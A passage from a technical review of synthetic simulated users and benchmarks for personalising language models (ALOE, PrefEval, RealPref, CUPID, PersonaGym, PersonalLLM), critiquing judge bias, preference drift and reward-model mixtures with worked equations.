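But fine-tuning on the rejected answers, which were written without an extract, also raised the scores of Qwen2, Llama 3 and OLMo, by about half as much as fine-tuning on the preferred answers did. Mistral's score did not change. At turn 1, the rejected answers raised Qwen2's score from 2.87 to 3.80, most of the way to the 4.05 it reached with full training.

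The additional CodeActInstruct data can't explain the gain, at least for Qwen2, because fine-tuning on that data alone lowered its average from 3.81 to 3.40. The gain must come from qualities that GPT-4o's answers have even without information about the user, such as a natural tone.

The difference between the two kinds of answer is a better estimate of what tailoring adds. It ranges from 0.34 points for Mistral to 0.41 for Qwen2, well below the full gain of 0.70 to 1.76 points. Even this may be too high, since the preferred answers could also be more concise or fit the conversation better.

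### GPT-4o as writer, user and judge

GPT-4o wrote the personas that the researchers didn't write by hand. It also played the users, wrote both answers in every pair, played the test users and gave the scores. Using one model for all these roles could inflate the results in several ways.

First, the trained models imitate GPT-4o, and a judge may favour text that resembles its own. This bias could explain the gains from rejected answers, but GPT-4o's answers could also be better than those of a 7-billion-parameter model.

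The judge's criteria also resemble the prompt used to write the preferred answers. Both call for a concise answer that suits the user's preferred topics and conversational style, so a model that learns to imitate the preferred answers is trained on the same qualities it is scored on.

GPT-4o's assumptions about people can also pass through every stage uncorrected. Suppose it associates shyness with a liking for gentle encouragement. The preferred writer will encourage a shy persona, the trained model will learn to do so, and the judge will reward it. No real shy person who finds encouragement patronising can affect the score.

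Wu and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o, with human raters. Three annotators each rated 50 answers, five from each turn, on the same 1 to 5 scale. Cohen's kappa between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.789, which is strong agreement and good evidence that GPT-4o scores answers much as people do.

The check does not settle the other problems. The annotators judged what a described person would like, so they could share GPT-4o's stereotypes, as in PERSONA's human check. They may also have rewarded a pleasant tone, so agreement could be high even if the scores mostly reflect tone. The 32.0% depends on agreement being as good for trained models as for the original ones, and 50 ratings per annotator are too few to show whether it is.

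As with PERSONA's labels, repeating the judgement with somebody else's persona would be more informative. If $S(y, u)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ and persona $u$, and $y_u$ is an answer that the model gave to user $u$, the average of

$$S(y_u, u) - S(y_u, u')$$

over random other personas $u'$ would measure the tailored part. Good tone would raise both scores equally and cancel out. Stereotypes would remain, since the judge would still apply them to the right persona.

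Some later projects have tied training even more closely to the judge. Zhao and colleagues trained their model with rewards from the same prompt that they used for testing, though with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025), the test scores themselves are the training signal. The method, ROSA, updates the model during the conversation. After each answer, GPT-5.6 gives a score $s$ from 1 to 5, which the program converts into a reward

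$$r = \frac{s - 3}{2}$$

between −1 and 1. The updated model writes the next answer, and the program resets it before the next persona.

On ALOE's personas, ROSA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 3.21 to 4.33 at turn 4 and from 4.70 to 4.99 at turn 10. A model that receives a judge's scores can therefore adapt to that judge within a few turns, but a real user would have to give honest feedback on every answer to get the same benefit. Because the model scored 4.70 at turn 10 even without ROSA, there is little room for improvement by the end of a conversation, and ALOE can now distinguish models mainly by their early turns.

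### Learning the profile and asking for what's missing

ALOE's released conversations include the extract for each turn. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these extracts to train a model to do the extractor's job. Their system, PersonalAgent, reads one message at a time and updates a written profile of the user, which it uses in its answers. Unlike ALOE's extractor, it is never given the full persona. The training reward depends on whether a different model, Qwen3 30B, rates the inferred profile as complete, consistent and free of invented facts.

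The table shows how well Qwen3 4B's answers suited the user, on a scale from 0 to 100. All three versions infer the profile turn by turn.

| Version | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 36.8 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the extracts | 20.1 | 65.8 | 47.9 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 23.1 | 83.5 | 69.1 |

Here the versions start close together and then move apart, which did not happen in ALOE's own results. Training rewarded the profile rather than the answer, so it was unlikely to make the answers more pleasant in general. The later gains are therefore more likely to come from knowing more about the user.

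Zhang, Wang and colleagues also compared the judges' scores for inferred profiles with those of four human annotators. Kappa averaged 0.778 for Qwen3 30B and 0.785 for GPT-4.1, which they used to evaluate the profiles. These values are close to ALOE's, but the task is more factual because the judge compares an inferred profile with a known one instead of predicting what somebody would enjoy.

Even a model that uses everything the user has said will lack some facts about them. If the chemistry teacher asks for a holiday cottage before mentioning her greyhound, the best response is to ask whether she is bringing any pets. ALOE's pairs give little direct training in asking such questions, because the writer of the preferred response is told to answer with whatever the extract contains.

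To test it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built an extension called ALOE-Unseen, with 3,820 conversations. If $P_{\text{full}}$ is the full persona and $P_{\text{revealed}}$ the part revealed in a conversation, GPT-4.1 selects a fact from

$$P_{\text{full}} \setminus P_{\text{revealed}}$$

that would affect a recommendation, such as a food allergy. The researchers then add a user question that can't be answered well without it. The model has to recognise that its profile lacks the necessary information and ask for it.

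The original Qwen3 4B scored 34.7% on this test, and a version trained with DPO scored 49.6%. PersonalAgent scored 68.4% after additional fine-tuning on explanations of which facts were missing. On ordinary ALOE conversations, the three scored 70.8%, 78.4% and 87.5%, so noticing a gap in the profile was harder for all three than recording what the user had said.

For both datasets, the researchers randomly assigned 90% of the conversations to training and the rest to testing. Because ALOE's personas draw on so few personality texts, PersonalAgent may have learned to recognise those descriptions, and it could score lower for users with an unfamiliar temperament.

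## Simulating preferences that depend on context or change over time

ALOE's users reveal their personas gradually, but the personas never change. The chemistry teacher is dry-humoured and impatient in every conversation, whether she asks about rust or a sick greyhound. Real people want different things in different situations, often don't say what they want, and sometimes change their minds. Simulated users in newer datasets behave in some of these ways.

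### Preferences mentioned in passing

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots act on preferences a user stated earlier. Its benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics. Each is paired with a later question whose standard answer would probably go against the preference. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Between the preference and the question, the researchers insert up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) of unrelated conversations between other people and chatbots.

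Every preference appears in three forms, which makes 3,000 test cases. In the first, the user states it in one sentence. In the second, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts some or turns them down. In the third, the user reveals the preference in a single sentence during a conversation of four to eight turns about something else.

PrefEval also has a multiple-choice version in which only one of four answers fits the preference, so each question could supply three preference pairs. But a simulated user in PrefEval is little more than a single preference, so the data can't show which preferences tend to occur together.

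Even when the user had stated the preference outright, most of the models, which date from 2024, followed it less than 10% of the time after ten turns of other conversation. Many could do better when prompted. On questions about restaurants, adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% and o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. After 300 turns, o1-preview still scored 98% with the reminder, but Gemini scored only 5%. So at ten turns Gemini mainly failed to use the preference it had read, and by 300 turns it probably could no longer find it.

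*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) spreads preferences over a longer simulated life. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 users based on PersonaHub descriptions, each with a biography, a series of life events and ten preferences. GPT-4.1 also writes three more preferences per user that follow from the first ten but never appear in the conversations. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products. The benchmark has 1,300 preferences in total.

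A RealPref user can state a preference directly, mention it during a conversation about a related topic, imply it through tone or metaphor, or reveal it through experiences spread over several sessions. In the last case, the user is open to something at first, has an experience that changes this, and later talks about how it went. RealPref adds random conversations to lengthen the histories from about 2,000 tokens to as many as 247,000.

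The tested models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse as histories grew longer and preferences became less explicit. They also did worse when they had to derive a preference from other preferences.

RealPref also shows that answer options can easily give a preference away. For example, if a user dislikes seafood, all three wrong options contain seafood, so a model can pick out the right one without any information about the user. On multiple-choice questions, most models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Guo and colleagues presented the same options one at a time and asked whether each was suitable, scores fell closer to the 50% expected by chance. Preference pairs built from such options would be less exposed to this problem because they contain only two answers.

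### Eight contexts for one persona

In CUPID, Kim and colleagues attach each preference to a context factor, such as a person, object, place or activity in the user's life. For each of the 252 personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes eight factors, each with a short background story and a preference. The last two factors are similar but have contradictory preferences. The model then plans 13 sessions with an assistant in chronological order.

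The paper's main example is a researcher who wants help writing papers. When the co-author is Dr. Chen, the researcher wants to focus on classical methods because the two have disagreed before. The researcher is happy to use computational methods with Dr. Park, who argued for them.

Suppose a session begins with a request to revise the methods section of the paper with Dr. Chen. (The messages in this example are invented.) The request names the co-author but not the preference. The assistant suggests adding a simulation. GPT-4o, in the role of the researcher, compares this answer with a checklist of the preference's parts and scores it from 1 to 10. It then hints at the problem without naming the preference, perhaps by writing that Dr. Chen would stop reading at the second paragraph. The exchange continues until the score reaches 10. Kim and colleagues chose a weak assistant, Llama 3.1 8B,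 because it needs more corrections and each one reveals more about the preference.

A program makes three test cases from the 13 sessions. Each test case has eight earlier sessions and a new request. The table shows how this works if the new request concerns Dr. Chen. We added the researcher's change of mind about Dr. Chen's papers to the example.

| Earlier sessions | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing |
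|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Chen, classical methods | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dr. Park, computational methods | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dr. Chen, computational methods after a change of mind | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other contexts | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **Correct preference for the new request** | classical | classical | computational |

The 252 personas yield 756 test cases. The model under test has to state the preference that applies to the new request. Precision is the share of its inferred details that are correct, and recall is the share of the true details that it found. The F1 score combines the two:

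$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The next table gives F1 scores in per cent for four of the ten models. For the last column, the models received only the sessions that involved the same preference as the new request.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
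| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 66.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best overall, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. The main difficulty was choosing the right sessions. In a sample of 50 poor answers from DeepSeek-R1, 86% relied on a preference from the wrong context. Writing a suitable answer was much easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers averaged 9.63 out of 10 when it was given the preference and 7.16 when it had to work from the history.

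Most models scored highest on changing preferences, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be the hardest. A closer look suggested that models give more weight to recent sessions, where the new preference appears.

Human annotators checked whether the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers then revised about 9% of the test cases. The annotators also rated the new requests 4.08 out of 5 for realism. This rating doesn't measure whether a person in the researcher's position would have changed their mind.

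### A user, an assistant and a distractor

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, object that earlier datasets treat users as fixed. They describe theirs as a "dynamic latent preference process", by which they mean hidden preferences that emerge as the user reacts to answers. Their system, PersonaGym, uses separate language models for the user, the assistant and a distractor that makes the user's messages messier:

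1. A program draws a persona, which is a list of settings such as age band, tone, urgency and preferred answer length, and hides some of them at random.
2. A language model turns the remaining settings into instructions for the user model, called the preference specification.
3. The program takes a task from a public dataset, such as a coding question. Half the time, the user model rewrites it in the persona's style.
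4. The assistant answers. If the user model isn't satisfied, it writes a follow-up request. Otherwise, the conversation ends.
5. The distractor alters some of the user's messages. It may add typos, remove details such as a budget, or make a request ambiguous or contradictory.

The label comes from what the user does next. For the answer at turn $t$,

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user writes a follow-up request} \\ 1 & \text{if the conversation ends} \end{cases}$$

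These labels rate single answers, so they don't form preference pairs. Ma and colleagues released about 2,000 personas and more than 10,000 conversations as PersonaAtlas. Each conversation cost about 25 cents to generate at GPT-5.2's February 2026 prices.

In one published conversation, the user is under 18, works in marketing, has never used AI before, is in a hurry and has a low tolerance for errors.

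| Turn | The user's request | The assistant's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product copy for a drying frame, fast: sample lines about its line space, what can hang on it, mounting options and material | Three promotional lines, a list, and two sentences on mounting and material | 0 |
| 2 | Less like an advert: five lines of 8–12 words, a more specific list, one plain sentence on mounting and material | Five new lines, a revised list and one sentence | 0 |
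| 3 | Less repetition, a list split into "definitely" and "maybe", and two neutral versions of the sentence to choose from | New lines, a split list and two sentences | 1, if the user chose to stop |

The user clearly shows the persona's urgency and caution by mentioning a deadline and wanting the list split to avoid overpromising about rugs. Other settings, such as a preference for the programming language Java, never come up. The settings are also an odd combination for a teenager, and another published user is a technical beginner over 60 who prefers Rust.

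The last answer still has mistakes. Two of the five lines have only seven words, and neither version of the sentence mentions the material, which the user asked for from the start. A user with little tolerance for errors would probably have complained. If the user model ended the conversation here, the label records satisfaction with an answer that didn't meet the request. Human annotators agreed with 89% of such labels, but real users also stop because they run out of time or give up.

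Ma and colleagues used PersonaAtlas to train small models that rewrite a user's prompt, based on earlier conversations, before a chatbot answers it. A language-model judge that could read the persona scored the answers. The average personalisation score rose from 5.41 to 7.20, while the task-completion score fell slightly, from 8.48 to 8.26.

The reported gains are similar on a "real-world" test set, for which 99 people edited the user's messages in generated conversations to match a given profile. The editing probably made the wording more natural, but the preferences still came from the profiles rather than the editors.

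### A week in the life of 1,000 personas

Preferences about a proactive assistant, which offers help without being asked, also depend on the moment. The same reminder can be welcome over breakfast and annoying during a meeting. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated such an assistant with 1,000 adult personas sampled from Nemotron-Personas-USA, NVIDIA's census-based collection.

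GPT-4.1 wrote a week-long schedule for each persona, and the assistant suggested actions at points where it might step in. For example, one persona is a 52-year-old human resources worker in Arizona who coaches his son's soccer team, and one of his situations is his morning wash between 6:30 and 6:55. The simulated user judged whether each suggested action was appropriate, explained why, and described how the assistant should have behaved. Every so often, the simulated user also summarised which of the assistant's actions had helped or disturbed them. The program added these summaries to later prompts, so earlier experiences could influence later reactions.

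The process produced about 100,000 examples, each with a preferred response and a description of the preference. The preferences fall into five categories: timing, priorities, the assistant's autonomy, communication style and adaptation to context.

Five people gave 1,000 ratings to 600 examples, judging whether each preference was plausible for the described person in the given situation. They rated 67.4% usable, 24.9% borderline and 7.7% unusable. Xuan and colleagues combine the first two groups to report that 92.3% were at least acceptable. The raters read isolated examples, so they couldn't judge whether a persona's reactions developed realistically over the week.

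Xuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on data from 10, 100 and 1,000 personas, with 100 activities each, to find out how many personas are useful. The largest improvement came between 10 and 100. From 100 to 1,000, the scores for timing and overall quality fell slightly. They suggest that the additional personas mostly repeated preferences the model had already seen.

The experiment has two limitations. First, the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000 along with the number of personas, so the early gain could have come from more data. Comparing 100 personas with 100 activities each against 10 personas with 1,000 each would separate the two effects. Second, the test users came from the same kind of simulation as the training data. The test can't measure how well a model handles kinds of people that GPT-4.1 never simulates, so real users might still benefit from a more varied training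 population.

Another test supports this concern. The researchers kept the trained assistant the same and changed the model that simulated the user. Timing agreement is the share of moments at which the assistant spoke or stayed silent as the user wanted. The quality score combines the user's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model playing the user | Timing agreement | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, which also generated the training data | 0.875 | 0.923 |
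| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.546 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.404 | 0.946 |

With other simulated users, the assistant chose the right moment to interrupt much less often. Much of what it had learned about timing was therefore specific to when GPT-4.1's simulated users want to be interrupted.

Xuan and colleagues also asked 34 people to compare responses from the personalised assistant and a non-personalised version. Each participant saw ten everyday situations and, for each, picked the response that felt more appropriate. They chose the personalised response in 62% of comparisons.

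However, the researchers had not tailored these responses to the participants, who knew nothing about the personas behind them. The 62% measures how often people preferred a response written for somebody else to a generic one. This suggests that the training made the assistant behave more appropriately in general, for instance by asking before acting. The result is no evidence that the assistant can satisfy a particular person's tastes. The researchers treat the figure as descriptive because they designed the sample to detect a preference rate of about 74%.

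### The rule behind the change

A simulated user whose preferences change needs a rule for the changes. If $p_t$ is the preference in session $t$ and $c_t$ the context, the rule is a probability distribution

$$P(p_{t+1} \mid p_1, \dots, p_t,\; c_1, \dots, c_{t+1})$$

Nobody knows how real people's preferences are distributed across contexts and over time. In a synthetic dataset, the designers choose this distribution, either directly or through the language model they use, and a model trained on the data can at best learn the distribution they chose.

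CUPID's rule is simple enough to write down. The correct preference is always the one from the latest session with the same context factor:

$$\hat{p} = p_k, \qquad k = \max\{\,i : c_i = c_{\text{new}}\,\}$$

This works for all 756 test cases by design. A model could learn it from similar data and score perfectly without any information about why or when people change their minds.

Suppose a user who normally wants short answers asks for a long one. The change could be lasting, or it could be temporary because the user is preparing for an exam. Let $q$ be the share of such changes that last. A model that follows the latest request will be right about the next session with probability $q$, and a model that sticks to the old habit will be right with probability $1-q$. In CUPID, $q$ is 1 because the old preference never returns. If $q$ were 0.3 among real users, a model that had learned from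 CUPID to follow the latest request would be wrong after 70% of such changes.

PersonaGym doesn't model this kind of change. Its program writes the preference specification once, before the conversation begins, and doesn't change it. The drying-frame user makes new requests at every turn, but the preferences behind them stay the same. A user can change their mind only through the distractor, which treats the change as noise. In RealPref, a preference begins with an event and then stays the same. The 1,000-persona study has no explicit rule for how preferences change, but GPT-4.1 writes the summaries that shape later reactions, so the changes follow its assumptions about people.

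These datasets are still useful for finding weaknesses. A model that can't follow CUPID's simple rule will probably do poorly with real users, whose preferences change less predictably. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model could earn it just by relying on the latest session.

### Following the same people over time

To learn the real distribution, researchers would need repeated choices from the same people over months, with a record of the situation each time. Participants would have to judge some of the same answer pairs again. Otherwise, a different choice could be due to the new answers rather than to a change in the person.

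Some of these repeats would have to come within days to measure ordinary inconsistency. In the ten-participant study mentioned earlier, people repeated their choice after three days in 68.0% of cases. If everyone had a stable favourite and picked it 80% of the time, two independent choices would agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ of cases, so the result is compatible with no change in taste. In a study over several months, the reversal rate would have to be clearly above 32% to count as evidence of change.

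*PRISM-X* provides human data from two points in time, two years apart, for each participant who returned. But the second round tested new models, so differences between the rounds could come from changes in the models' answers as well as changes in participants' preferences. Two points also can't show when a preference changed, or whether it changed and then changed back.

Xuan and colleagues collected a shorter series, in which 34 participants each rated ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that stayed the same, or one that alternated. The adaptive assistant received higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction, but each group had only about 11 people, and the whole session, including the earlier comparisons, took about an hour.

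Ma and colleagues point out that privacy and consent make real conversation histories hard to collect and release. Xuan and colleagues warn that even with such histories, researchers might learn little about stable preferences for proactive assistants, because many people are still working out how they want these assistants to behave.

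## Building simulated users out of reward models

The simulated users described so far all depend on a language model that reads a persona and acts as the person it describes. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) uses no personas. Each of its users is a formula that combines the scores of ten existing reward models into one score for each answer.

Zollo and colleagues wanted to simulate thousands of users whose tastes were more complex than a preference for short answers, and they considered it reductive to derive preferences from race or gender. They also wanted to avoid using GPT-4 as a judge, because it is expensive and its behaviour can change over time.

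### From ten scores to one user

They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They collected 37,919 prompts from public datasets, removed those longer than 2,400 characters and drew 10,402 at random. About 78% come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.
2. Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answered every prompt.
3. Ten openly available reward models scored every answer, which makes 832,160 scores.
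4. For each simulated user, a program draws ten weights that add up to one.

The researchers deliberately chose strong language models for step 2 because they expected reward models to agree when one answer is good and another bad, but to disagree when all eight answers are good.

If $RM_b(x,y)$ is the score that reward model $b$ gives to answer $y$, and $w_b^i$ is user $i$'s weight for that model, the user's own score is

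$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, RM_b(x,y)$$

The following invented example has three reward models instead of ten. User 1 has the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and user 2 has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step plan | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | **1.75** | 1.00 |
| Short friendly tip | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 | **1.75** |
| General overview | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

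Given the same two answers, a plan and a tip, user 1 prefers the plan and user 2 prefers the tip. PersonalLLM has many such disagreements, which PERSONA lacks.

The eight answers to a prompt form 28 pairs, so each user can label 291,256 pairs without further calls to a language model. Unlike PRISM's participants, PersonalLLM's users can also judge new answers, as long as someone runs the ten reward models on them.

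### How many reward models make up one user

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, $\alpha$, is the same for all ten models, so each model's weight averages 0.1 across users. Changing $\alpha$ only affects how evenly each user's weight is spread across the models.

The sum of a user's squared weights measures this. It is 1 if a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten have equal weight. For a Dirichlet distribution with ten components, the expected square of one weight is

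$$E[w_b^2] = \frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{10\alpha\,(10\alpha+1)}$$

and adding up ten of these gives

$$E\left[\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^2\right] = \frac{\alpha+1}{10\alpha+1}$$

Dividing 1 by this sum gives a rough number of reward models that make up a typical user.

| $\alpha$ | Expected sum of squared weights | Equivalent number of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
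| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

Zollo and colleagues analysed users at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used 0.05 in their experiments. At that setting, a typical user is equivalent to about 1.4 reward models, so a population of 1,000 is mostly ten clusters of about 100 users, with some mixtures in between.

Changing $\alpha$ doesn't add new tastes. Lowering it moves users closer to the ten original models, while raising it moves them all towards the average of the ten and makes their choices more alike.

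The ten models may not represent ten distinct tastes. Judging by their names, three come from the OpenAssistant project and another three from a single developer's account. If three related models rank answers similarly, their shared taste gets an average weight of 0.3. How common a taste is among the simulated users then depends on how many published reward models share it.

### Two things a weighted sum can't do

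Suppose all ten reward models score answer A above answer B. Write $d_b$ for model $b$'s score for A minus its score for B. The same difference for user $i$ is

$$R^i(x,A) - R^i(x,B) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, d_b$$

Every $d_b$ is positive, and the weights are never negative and add up to one, so the sum is positive for every user. This means that no user will prefer B, however many are drawn.

A bias that all ten reward models have is therefore shared by every simulated user. If all ten had learned from human raters to reward confidence, for example, every PersonalLLM user would prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one.

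Zollo and colleagues looked for shared tastes by training a small statistical model for each user to predict that user's best- and worst-scoring answers from simple features. Users varied in whether they liked long answers or bulleted lists, which is reassuring because a shared bias about length was an obvious risk. But most users liked educational content and disliked very formal answers, so few of the simulated users resemble someone who enjoys formality.

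A weighted sum also works against compromises. Take two reward models, one that rewards technical detail and one that rewards warmth, and three answers with these scores:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Score for a user with weight $w$ on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dense and cold | 3 | 0 | $3w$ |
| B: warm and vague | 0 | 3 | $3(1-w)$ |
| C: fairly detailed, fairly warm | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The larger of $3w$ and $3(1-w)$ is always at least 1.5, so A or B beats C for every choice of weights.

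If C scored 1.6 on both, it would win when $3w < 1.6$ and $3(1-w) < 1.6$, so $w$ would have to be between 0.467 and 0.533. With evenly spread weights, 6.7% of users would fall in this range. With weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution at $\alpha = 0.05$, only about 0.6% would, because nearly every user's $w$ is close to 0 or 1.

Real people may well choose C. Somebody who needs both qualities might judge an answer by the weaker one, so A and B would score 0 and C would score 1.4. A weighted sum can't represent this person, because in a sum extra detail can always make up for missing warmth.

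The problem also affects the training data. In their experiments, Zollo and colleagues made each preference pair from a user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In the first version of the example, C nearly always ranks second, so it would hardly ever appear in a pair.

### Scores on different scales

Reward models don't share a unit of measurement, so one model's scores might differ by 10 points where another's differ by 1.

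If $s_b$ is the typical gap between model $b$'s scores for different answers, the model's share of influence on a user is roughly

$$\frac{w_b\, s_b}{\sum_c w_c\, s_c}$$

If a user puts a weight of 0.2 on a reward model with typical score gaps of 10 and a weight of 0.8 on one with typical score gaps of 1, the first model has $2/2.8$, or 71%, of the influence. The user usually chooses as the first model does, even though the second has the larger weight.

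The usual remedy is to subtract each model's average score and divide by its standard deviation before combining the scores. The paper doesn't describe this step. Without it, the table of concentration parameters describes the weights correctly but may misrepresent the simulated users' tastes, because models with large score gaps influence far more users than you would expect from their weights.

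One of the ten models also has "cost" in its name, which usually means that a model scores how harmful an answer is. Higher costs mean worse answers, so its scores would need their sign reversed before being averaged with rewards.

Rescaling wouldn't remove the two limits above. Multiplying a model's scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged, so if all ten models rank A above B, they still do afterwards. In the compromise example, C would still lose for every weight.

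### More variety than one prompted reward model

To measure how much the users disagree, Zollo and colleagues had populations of 1,000 simulated users pick their favourite answer to each of 1,000 test prompts. For comparison, they used persona prompting, in which a model reads a short description of a person, here taken from PersonaHub, and judges the answers for that person.

| | PersonalLLM users | Persona prompting |
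|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one answer wins a majority | about half | close to 90% |
| Prompts on which at least five answers are somebody's favourite | about 60% | about 30% |

The number of personas is 1,000 in the conference version of the paper and 500 in the preprint by Zollo and colleagues. Under persona prompting, four of the eight language models received most of the votes, whereas PersonalLLM's users spread their votes more widely.

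The baseline was weak, however. The model that read the personas was one of the ten reward models from which the researchers built their simulated users. It was trained to score answers rather than play a character, so a line about a person's job may have had little effect on its scores. The comparison didn't include GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the judges in PERSONA and FSPO, which could well produce more disagreement among the personas.

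Variety is also easy to produce. If 1,000 users picked among the eight answers at random, the most popular answer would get about 14% of the votes, no answer would win a majority, and each of the eight would be somebody's favourite on practically every prompt. By these measures, random users would be much more varied than PersonalLLM's simulated users.

Some of the disagreement among PersonalLLM's simulated users may be close to random. One published example asks for five words that rhyme with "cat". All eight answers list words such as "bat", "hat" and "mat", and differ mainly in order, formatting and whether they have an introductory sentence. People would probably be indifferent, but the reward models score each answer and the formula can't treat slightly different scores as a tie, so every simulated user ends up with a favourite.

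Unlike people, the simulated users also pick the same answer every time researchers repeat a question. Zollo and colleagues scored answers one at a time because some reward models give slightly different scores when they process several together.

The simulated users disagreed more on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts that begin with "who", "when" or "where". We would expect the same of people, since factual questions leave less room for taste, so this pattern is better evidence that the disagreement is meaningful.

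### A population score on opinion surveys

Zollo and colleagues also compared their simulated users with people. They gave them questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, and had them score each possible response as an answer. One question is how worried the respondent is about computer programs making hiring decisions, with options from "Very worried" to "Not at all worried".

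For each question, the representativeness score is $1 - W$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions, also called the earth mover's distance, which was used to evaluate Synthia. PersonalLLM's users scored 0.839 against the American population overall, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also had the highest score for 59 of 60 demographic groups. The exception was people who hadn't finished high school, for whom OpenAI's small model ada scored 0.835 and PersonalLLM's users scored 0.832.

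The competing models include ada and text-davinci-003 from OpenAI and two models from AI21 Labs, all released before ChatGPT. Beating such old models in 2025 is weak evidence of how PersonalLLM compares with current ones.

A high score is also less impressive than it looks. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options on a scale, and a simulated population picks at random, with 25% for each. The distance adds up the differences between the cumulative shares. If moving everybody from one end of the scale to the other counts as a distance of 1, it is

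$$W = \frac{|0.40-0.25| + |0.70-0.50| + |0.90-0.75|}{3} \approx 0.17$$

The random population therefore scores 0.83. This is one invented question, and random answers would do worse on questions where nearly everybody agrees. Still, it shows that a model that spreads its answers widely can resemble a divided public without any information about people's opinions. This helps explain why ada scored higher than the much more capable text-davinci-003 in every demographic group.

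The score also compares whole populations, so it doesn't test whether each simulated user's opinions go together as a real person's would.

### Learning from examples and from similar users

Zollo and colleagues ran two experiments to show how researchers might use the dataset. In both, Llama 3 8B answered one prompt for each of 1,000 test users, and that user's formula scored the answer. The model learned about the user only from examples in its prompt, a method called in-context learning.

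In the first experiment, the examples came from up to five earlier prompts that resemble the new one. The model did best when it saw only the user's favourite answers. Adding the least-liked answers made the results worse, even though the contrast should have given it more information about the user.

Llama 3 8B did better with every type of example than with none, even when the examples were least-liked answers falsely labelled as favourites. All eight language models that wrote the examples are stronger than Llama 3 8B, so it benefited from imitating any of them. Similarly, models in ALOE improved even when trained on rejected answers. Llama 3 8B still gained more from least-liked answers when the prompt correctly described them as disliked.

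The second experiment is about new users. Each test user has a history of only five random prompts, which may have nothing to do with the new question. The system therefore borrows examples from a database of 10,000 other users with 50 prompts each:

1. For each user, it subtracts the embedding of the least-liked answer from the embedding of the favourite for every prompt, and averages the differences.
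2. It finds the 20 stored users whose averages are most similar to the new user's.
3. From their 1,000 prompts, it picks the three closest to the new question.
4. It shows Llama 3 8B these users' favourite answers to the three prompts.

With $e(y)$ for the embedding of an answer and $n$ for the number of prompts, the average in step 1 is

$$e_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(e(y_k^+) - e(y_k^-)\big)$$

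This method did better than using the new user's own five prompts, though Zollo and colleagues call the gain small. Two simpler versions, one averaging only the favourite answers and the other only the least-liked, did worse than the full method.

Finding similar users should be fairly easy in this population. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it mostly means working out which of ten reward models dominates a user's preferences, and the database has about 1,000 users for each model. Real people probably don't fall into ten groups, so the search would be harder with them, though better methods might gain more than this deliberately simple one.

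### A testbed, according to its makers

Zollo and colleagues present PersonalLLM as a testbed for developing algorithms and don't claim that its simulated users are faithful models of human behaviour. They compare it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to test image recognition. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task either, but that methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications.

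This defence is reasonable for some purposes, because the simulated users' true preferences are known exactly and any laboratory can repeat an experiment with the same users. A method that can't learn the preferences of these consistent users from thousands of choices is unlikely to succeed with real people.

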